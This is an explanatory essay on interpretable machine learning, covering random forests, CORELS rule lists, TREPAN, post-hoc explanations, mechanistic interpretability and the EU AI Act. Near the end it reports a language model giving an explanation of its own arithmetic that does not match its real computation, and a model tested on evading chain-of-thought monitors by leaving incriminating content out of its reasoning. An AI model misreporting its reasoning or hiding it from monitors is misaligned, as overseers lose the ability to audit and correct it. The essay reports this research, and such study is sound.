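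This approach is as fast as counting, because the program does not have to consult anyone while it compares trees. But its predictions depend on the people who took part in the experiments. Piltaver's experts and students differed by 25 percentage points on the same discovery questions, so a tree that suits one group may not suit the other.

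## Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Shapiro's readable solution to his chess ending took somewhat more memory and time than the opaque trees, but it made no mistakes. Chess endgames are unusual because an expert can keep correcting the rule until it is right about every position. Nobody can do that with records of patients or borrowers, and the most accurate program for them may be one that nobody can read. From the 1990s, most machine learning researchers assumed that the most accurate program would be unreadable, and they largely stopped insisting on readable output.

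### How accuracy became the goal

The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that neural networks and decision trees attracted young computer scientists, physicists and engineers in the mid-1980s, who used them for problems such as speech, handwriting and financial markets. They judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. This is easy to measure with a public dataset, since a researcher only has to hold back some cases, train the program on the rest and count the errors on the cases held back. Separate groups can then compare their results. Measuring whether people understand a model is harder, because a researcher has to recruit readers and the answer depends on who they are.

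In 1994 Michie, David Spiegelhalter and Charles Taylor published the results of the Statlog Project, which compared 18 classification methods. In *Learning concepts from data*, Michie (1998) complained that people who searched large datasets for new classifiers judged them by accuracy and often treated transparency as secondary. He gave examples where he thought the priorities should be different. Chemists who design drugs want a rule that gives them new leads and few false positives. People who screen fossil fuel emissions for hazardous components want few false negatives. Trainee pilots in a simulator could get real-time advice based on a learned rule for controlling the aircraft.

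The emissions example shows a problem with plain accuracy. If 10 samples in 1,000 are hazardous, a program that labels every sample safe is 99 per cent accurate. But a researcher can address this without readable rules, by training an opaque program to treat a missed hazard as worse than a false alarm. The chemists and the pilots are better examples of why readability matters, since they have to learn something from the rule.

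### Why a vote of many trees is hard to read

Among the new methods, combinations of decision trees did the most to separate accuracy from readability. Breiman's preferred version, the random forest, contains perhaps 100 trees. The program introduces some randomness as it grows each tree, for instance by choosing each test from a few randomly selected attributes. Every tree classifies a new case, and the most common result is the forest's prediction.

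Voting helps if the trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together in only 10.4 per cent. Real trees share many of their mistakes because they learn from the same data, so the benefit is usually smaller. It was still large enough to impress people. Breiman compared forests with single trees from CART, a program that he and three colleagues had described in 1984. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets, including these seven:

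| Dataset | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

In a single tree, each case follows one path, and the tests along it are the reason for the verdict. In a forest of 100 trees, the case follows 100 paths. A forest of three tiny trees is enough to show the difficulty. Imagine that they decide which patients need a scan:

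- The first tree recommends a scan for patients with a fever and a cough.
- The second recommends a scan for patients with a fever and weight loss.
- The third recommends a scan for patients with a cough and weight loss.

Each tree requires two symptoms, but the forest recommends a scan only for patients with all three. A patient with only a fever and a cough gets one vote out of three. Someone could read every tree correctly and still miss this, because no single tree contains the forest's rule.

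If the three trees used six different symptoms, two each, the forest's rule would still be easy to put into words, since the patient would need at least two of the three pairs. But a single tree that checks the pairs in order needs 16 tests to express that rule. It needs 110 tests if the forest has five such trees, and 5,502 if it has nine. The trees in a real forest are larger and overlap in irregular ways, so the forest's rule usually has no short description in words either. Breiman called it a "Herculean task" to trace how 100 trees produced their result.

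### Breiman's case for accuracy

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He knew how useful a readable tree could be. In the late 1970s he had studied delays in criminal trials and shown a large decision tree to a group of Colorado judges. One of its tests separated out District N, where cases took longer, and as Breiman was leaving he heard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

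Breiman nevertheless concluded that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and that researchers should first find the most accurate predictor and then try to understand it. His main argument was that a model that predicts badly is a poor imitation of whatever produced the data. Scientists who study such a model may draw false conclusions about the world, even if the model is easy to read.

He also pointed out that the data often don't determine a single best model. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well. He gave three possible equations with almost entirely different variables, so each would lead to a different conclusion about which variables mattered. In his experiments with trees, removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training examples could produce a very different tree with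 almost the same error rate.

This objection is strong against treating a readable tree as a discovery about the world, but weaker against Michie's demand, because a supervisor mainly needs to know how the program reaches its decisions. A readable tree shows that accurately even if another tree would have done just as well.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Breiman's comparisons are incomplete because the readable models he considered were mostly linear equations and CART trees. CART chooses its tests one at a time, much as ID3 does, so it can miss a good small tree. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two attributes is true, a tree with three tests can get every case right. But if all four combinations are equally common, neither attribute reduces the uncertainty by itself, so the program may start with an irrelevant attribute that happens to match the answers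 slightly better. The tree then grows much larger than necessary.

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She was writing mainly about high-stakes decisions that use structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful attributes such as age or blood pressure. She argued that simple and complex methods often do about equally well on such data once the data is properly prepared. Earlier evidence came from Holte (1993), who found in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* that the best single-attribute rule was usually as accurate as the rules from most learning programs.

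Rudin's best-known example is about predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. American courts use a commercial system for this called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors and whose formula is secret. A program called CORELS learned the following list from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:              predict arrest
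else if age is 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:              predict arrest
else:                                            predict no arrest
```

In the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The list also makes it easy to see what a judge might object to. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no previous offences.

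CORELS searches for the best whole list instead of choosing rules one at a time. It scores a list by adding a penalty for each rule to the fraction of training cases the list gets wrong, so it weighs errors against size, as the minimum description length principle does. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

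The COMPAS example is less decisive than it looks, because Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is not a product of machine learning and would apparently be interpretable if its owners published it. The comparison therefore shows that a public rule can match a secret one, but it does not show that three rules can match the best opaque learning program. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting several kinds of reoffending, though this does not mean that either method is good enough to decide who goes to prison.

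A simple model may also lose less accuracy in everyday use because it needs fewer entries. If clerks make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Not every mistake changes the prediction, but a test on clean data would miss those that do.

Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid suggests that readable models can also help people improve the data. On a fixed dataset, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent. Because engineers could read the simpler models, they spotted faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method had. This is her account of one project, but it fits Shapiro's experience with the chess expert who looked for errors in readable trees.

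Credit scoring provides a more direct comparison. The organisers of a 2018 competition asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data, and her team won a prize with one. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac had told Breiman that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

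### The argument from many good models

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. For him it was a reason to distrust the story that any one model tells. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses it to argue that an accurate simple model probably exists. The argument has four steps:

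1. Outcomes are often partly random, given what the records contain. Of two people with identical records, one may be arrested again and the other not.
2. This noise limits the accuracy of every model, and it makes very complicated ones unreliable on new cases. Many different models therefore end up about equally good.
3. If the set of good models is large, it contains some complicated models together with everything sufficiently close to them.
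4. Simple models can often come close to complicated ones, as a curve with two bends can stay close to a curve with ten. The set therefore probably contains a simple model too.

Researchers can't usually inspect the whole set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, suggests trying several very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the set is more likely to be large.

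The fourth step is an assumption, and it can fail even when the data are noisy. Suppose a light comes on when an odd number of 20 switches are up, except that a fault reverses the result 10 per cent of the time. The best possible rule is right 90 per cent of the time. A decision tree that leaves out even one switch is right only half the time, and a tree that tests all 20 on every path has more than a million leaves. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) relies on stated assumptions to prove that a simpler model exists, and describes proving this for a particular problem as a challenge in practice.

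Having many good models does not guarantee that one of them is readable. Shapiro's 50 faultless chess trees were all large and hard to follow. They expressed the same verdicts in different ways, whereas Rudin's argument depends on models that make different predictions. Shapiro got a readable solution by naming new concepts, which no search through trees built only from the original attributes could have done.

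Even when the argument works, a simple model that is "about as accurate" as the best one may make noticeably more mistakes. If the set includes every model within one percentage point of the best, the simple one may make 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 cases. A mathematically simple model may also be hard for people to use. Someone still has to find the model, too, although programs are getting better at this. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), for example, presents a program that finds sets of nearly optimal small trees, from which an expert could choose the most sensible one.

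### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence that readable models can be accurate comes from additive models rather than trees or rule lists. An additive model has a separate curve for each attribute, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Each curve converts the attribute's value into a score, and the model adds up the scores. More elaborate versions also score pairs of attributes.

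Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that in practice the curves and surfaces of the most accurate additive models are too irregular for people to check. He restricted a model to 15 simple components, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two attributes. He then compared it on six datasets with other methods, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading additive model. The first three rows of the table show the size of the errors, so lower is better. The other rows show AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

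| Dataset | Linear model | 15 simple components | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle hire | 141.9 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Survival on the *Titanic* | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

How much accuracy a simpler model loses depends heavily on the problem. For diabetes and the *Titanic*, it loses almost none, but the simple components have errors 27 per cent larger than the EBM's for house prices and 34 per cent larger for bicycle hire. Even the 15 components are not readable in the sense Michie wanted, since few people could add up 15 heights from contour maps in their heads.

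There is less evidence that rules and single trees can be as accurate as less readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and others of 16 classification problems in drug research. Combinations of trees were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but choosing a readable model led to only a limited loss of accuracy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a way to train single trees for small tables by adjusting the whole tree together. These trees beat those built by other methods on most benchmark datasets without being larger. For more complex tables, the paper still uses combinations of trees.

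Meanwhile, opaque models have improved. The newest kind is the tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on many other tables that can make predictions for a new one after receiving its examples as input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared one of these, TabPFN, with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a series of trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Across 49 classification datasets, TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. That claim looks too strong given this average gain, unless the gain came entirely from datasets with little noise.

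Results on medical tables are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives AUC figures for eight of them. A newer version, TabPFN-3, scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but by less than the variation between runs. XGBoost scored higher on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). On the other four tables, the two were within 0.01 of each other. By the survey's rule of thumb, such similar results are a mild sign that a simple model might also do well, but neither program is readable, so someone would have to test a simple model on the same tables.

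Simple models look much worse on public leaderboards. TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and fixes the rating of an untuned random forest at 1,000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). In one leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), tuned linear models have a rating of 949 and win only 16.5 per cent of their comparisons. But a method that is better by a tenth of a point on every dataset wins every comparison, so ratings don't show how much accuracy people would lose. The same table includes a more useful measure, the gap between each method's error and the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the best method's error is 35 per cent lower than that of tuned linear models and 28 per cent lower than that of the untuned forest. The linear models are therefore well behind the leaders but not far behind an ordinary forest, which is also too complex for people to read. Linear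 models are also only one kind of readable model.

Accuracy depends a lot on which readable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, EBMs and programs that search for a short formula usually did best. For classifying cases, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. Finding one kind of tree inaccurate therefore does not show that readable models in general are inaccurate. The methods that aimed for the smallest models took much longer to train.

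Some researchers combine a readable model with an opaque one. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a small tree for the cases it can decide well and passes the rest to an opaque model. Across 13 datasets, small trees and rule lists did this about equally well, with differences of at most 0.4 percentage points on the three largest. Combining the models keeps most of the accuracy, but the opaque model is likely to get the difficult cases, where a doctor or judge may most want a reason.

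*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a model whose predictions are weighted averages of the outcomes of earlier cases. If three earlier patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had the disease, the prediction is 0.8. On 55 datasets the model was about as accurate as existing foundation models. A doctor can look up the three patients, but a neural network still determines how similar they are to the new patient, and the doctor gets no general rule to apply to the next case.

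### Images and language

None of this carries over directly to images or language. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader, and it stops working if the object moves slightly. Breiman's results already suggest this difference. Among the seven datasets in his table, forests improved on single trees the most for handwritten digits and letters, and the least for diabetes.

Rudin agrees that neural networks have a large advantage with images, but thinks they can still be made partly interpretable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on. People can see which parts the network matched, though the network learned its own measure of similarity.

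She explains the difference between the two kinds of data mainly by noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two patients with the same record may have different outcomes. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the next word in a sentence is often very uncertain, but large neural networks predict it far better than any short rule. Chess endgames have no noise, yet Shapiro's nine small trees were right about every position. His trees used attributes such as whether White can safely capture the rook, and nobody has a comparable list for pixels or words.

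## How does the demand for readable rules compare with today's interpretability research?

Neural networks now do most of the work with images and language, and nobody can read them in the way Michie wanted people to read a learned rule. People still want to know what a network has learned and why it gives a particular answer. Research on this goes by the names "interpretability" and "explainable AI", and it includes attempts to meet four different requests:

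- The learned model should itself be readable, as Michie wanted.
- Someone should extract a readable copy from an opaque model.
- Someone should explain a single decision after the model has made it.
- Researchers should work out the computation inside the model.

An explanation that satisfies one request often doesn't satisfy another. A diagram of a network's internal workings won't help a customer who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan. A regulator who learns the reason for her refusal still knows little about how the model treats everyone else.

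### A model that people can read

If a program uses a decision tree, people can read the same tree that the program uses to reach its verdicts. They can work out what it will do with any case without relying on a separate explanation that might differ from the model. This is one reason Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions.

A readable tree can still mislead people through the names of its attributes. "White can safely capture the rook" is a label for some lines of code, and if the code overlooks a stalemate, the reader will have a false belief about the program. People may also assume that the program's reason for a verdict is the real one. In two positions, Shapiro's readable trees accurately described the program's reason, but the real reason for the verdict was checkmate.

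### A readable copy of a network

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. It resembles ID3, but its verdicts come from the network. Quinlan and Shapiro had used endgame databases in a similar way, as a source of verdicts without reasons. TREPAN works as follows:

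1. Run the training examples through the network and label each with the network's verdict, even if it is wrong.
2. Start with a tree that has no tests, only one end point.
3. Pick the end point where another test could do most to improve the match with the network.
4. Collect at least 1,000 cases that would arrive there. If there are too few training examples, make up the rest by choosing a random value for each attribute, and have the network classify them.
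5. Find the best single test for separating the verdicts, then try to improve it by combining it with others.
6. Make a new end point for each outcome. Leave it alone if the network almost always gives the same verdict there.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when there is nothing left to expand or the tree has 15 tests.

In step 3, TREPAN scores each end point as *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive there, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. An end point with 40 per cent of the cases and 90 per cent agreement scores 0.04. One with 10 per cent of the cases and 50 per cent agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

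The made-up cases keep the tree from running out of examples towards the bottom, a common problem with trees. Four even splits of 303 patients leave about 19 in each branch, too few to choose the next test reliably. However, TREPAN chooses each feature's value separately, so some of its made-up patients may be impossible, such as a pregnant man, and the tree then has to match the network's output for them too.

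The combined tests in step 5 have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions". For example, a test could check whether a patient has at least two of fever, cough and weight loss. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express this.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks. Two used medical and political records, and two involved finding particular stretches of DNA: promoters, which help to switch genes on, and regions that code for proteins. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, which learned directly from the data:

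| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN tree agrees with the network | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in the C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
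| Tests in the TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN copied from the networks were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. A hospital that could accept 81.8 per cent accuracy instead of 84.5 could replace the network with the TREPAN tree. It would then no longer matter whether the tree matched the network, because the tree would be the model.

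If the network stays in use, the disagreements matter a great deal. For promoters, the tree and the network classified about 143 of every 1,000 cases differently. There are only two possible classes, so exactly one of them was right each time. Together with the accuracy figures, this means the tree was right on roughly 57 of the network's 94 mistakes. Someone who used the tree to find out where the network goes wrong would therefore miss most of its errors.

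Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and measured the size of the trees instead. They concluded that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but reported no test with readers. The size comparison also depends on what is counted. TREPAN's promoter tree had fewer tests than C4.5's, but its tests contained 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's.

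### Reasons for single decisions

Many post-hoc methods explain one decision at a time. A common approach is to change parts of the input and see whether the decision changes. This can work without knowledge of the model's internals, but the result depends on which changes are tested.

Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone with high debts, and also anyone with both a low income and a new job. An applicant with all three asks why the program refused her. A method that changes one fact at a time will show no difference in the result, because whichever fact it changes, one of the two grounds for refusal still applies. A method that changes two facts at once would show that she needs to reduce her debts and also either earn more or stay longer in her job.

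She can benefit from such an explanation without understanding the whole model. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A partial reason could make that harder. If the lender mentioned only the debts, she might pay them off and still not get the loan.

Language models add the problem that they can write a convincing explanation of almost anything. King warns that such an explanation may be a rationalisation unconnected to how the model reached its conclusion. He wants scientific explanations to be connected to the evidence, deduction or experiment that produced the result.

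### The computation inside a network

A tiny network shows what it means to work out an internal computation. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which can each be 0 or 1. A single unit adds them and subtracts 1, but gives 0 if the result is negative. The output is *a* + *b* minus twice the unit's value:

| *a* | *b* | Unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
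| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A tree with three tests gives the same output in all four cases, so by TREPAN's measure it would be a perfect copy. But the tree does no addition, and it would not help anyone predict what happens if the unit breaks. A researcher who has worked out that the unit detects two 1s can predict that, without it, the output will be 2 when both inputs are 1. Switching the unit off would confirm this.

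Researchers try to do the same with large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1.

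This description is clear and mathematically correct, but the model did not do the sum this way. A child could learn to add from it, so it would pass as a successful explanation in a trial that measured only the child's scores. It would not help anyone who needed to know what the model was doing.

Accounts of the internal computation can also be wrong. The Anthropic researchers traced the steps in a model that replaced parts of the network with more interpretable ones, so, as with TREPAN's trees, what they read might not match the original network. They checked their conclusions by altering the original network to see whether its behaviour changed as expected. They also had to name the parts themselves, and as with the concepts that Duce proposed to Bratko, a sensible name could still be wrong. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even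 a correct account may be too long for anyone to follow, which would put it outside Michie's human window.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles the commentary from Shapiro's chess program, but his full commentary listed every test the program used, while a chain of thought may leave out steps that affect the model's answer.

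According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in general Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that researchers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

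Astra's design is a separate worry. It is a "looped transformer", a network that sends its signals through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation without writing out its steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps.

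### Names for a machine's ideas

The induced chess trees were hard to follow partly because they had no names for the ideas players use. A neural network may instead have useful ideas that people have no names for. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study with four grandmasters, has proposed new words for these ideas. In 2025 she, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued that existing vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI because people and machines have different concepts.

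They showed how a person could give a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and training only the word's internal representation. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People were already familiar with both concepts. The paper proposes, but does not demonstrate, learning words for concepts that exist only in the model.

Logic programs have had a similar problem for decades. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes how Metagol learned a program that removes the first four items from a list. Metagol invented a relation for removing two items, called it "inv1", and used it twice. A reader can guess what "inv1" means in such a short program, but might badly need a better name in a harder one. The paper adds that many inductive logic programming systems cannot invent relations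 at all, and that most systems with this ability need a lot of human guidance.

In another 2025 paper, Kim, Hewitt and others proposed that language models teach people about the models themselves in conversation. The model would estimate what the user knows and adapt its explanations, and success would be judged by the user's understanding. This is close to ultra-strong learning. However, the proposal depends on a cooperative model, and the researchers accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes work with a model that might be deceptive.

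King made ultra-strong learning a goal for "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses, test them by experiment and revise them. He too thinks such a system should adapt its explanations to the reader. His strongest test is whether scientists can use what they learned from the system to solve problems or design experiments they couldn't before. This would test Michie's idea much better than noughts and crosses, but King's evidence that machines can teach in this way is still the 2018 Metagol trial.

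### Did Michie influence this work?

Michie influenced inductive logic programming through Stephen Muggleton, who took his doctorate under Michie at Edinburgh, wrote Duce and helped to establish the field. In their review, Muggleton, Cropper and colleagues still give readability as one of the field's main attractions. King used inductive logic programming in 1992 to study how drug molecules bind to their target, so he also adopted Michie's criterion from within this tradition.

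The tradition also passed on some of Michie's optimism. Cropper and colleagues write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. One of their examples uses two rules to find the last item in a list. If the list has only one item, that item is the last. Otherwise, the last item is the last item of the list that remains after removing the first. These rules are simple enough once someone has put them into words, but the second refers to itself, which Michalski had advised against.

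The connection with TREPAN is less direct. Craven and Shavlik wanted people to understand a system so that they could have confidence in it, and they hoped readable results would help scientists notice new relationships in their data. Michie had used similar arguments, but Craven and Shavlik cite nothing by him. They do cite Quinlan's book on C4.5, the successor to ID3, which began with Michie's exercise. So Michie helped shape the tools, whether or not Craven and Shavlik knew his arguments.

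*Learning to Play* claims that current work on explainable AI aims at Michie's strong grade. This later textbook points out a resemblance but doesn't show that researchers got the aim from him. The resemblance is only partial, because explaining why one loan was refused leaves most of what the machine has learned unstated. People could easily have reached Michie's general concern independently, since anyone who has to answer for an opaque program's decisions will want reasons. Outside logic programming, he probably anticipated more of this work than he influenced.

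### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations or people that use the systems in their work. The instructions must be comprehensible to them and cover matters such as accuracy, limitations and known risks.

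Article 13 does not require a readable model. A bank could use a neural network that nobody understands and still comply, as long as its staff could tell what a score means, how reliable it is and when not to rely on it. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a separate right to people who face certain decisions based on these systems. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is a legal version of the request for reasons after a single decision, but neither article sets a standard for how closely an explanation must match the model's computation.

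Article 13 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's timeline, which follows amendments that came into force in July 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the Act will generally cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on one of them, the definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

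Michie and Johnston thought that governments might one day refuse to certify a system for vital tasks if nobody could understand its strategies. The AI Act requires much less. The requirement in Article 13 is closer to what consultants recommended for the Hoogovens steel mill, which was more helpful displays.

Better displays do not guarantee better decisions, however. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were especially common in decision-making tasks, which are what staff at a bank or an employer would use these systems for.
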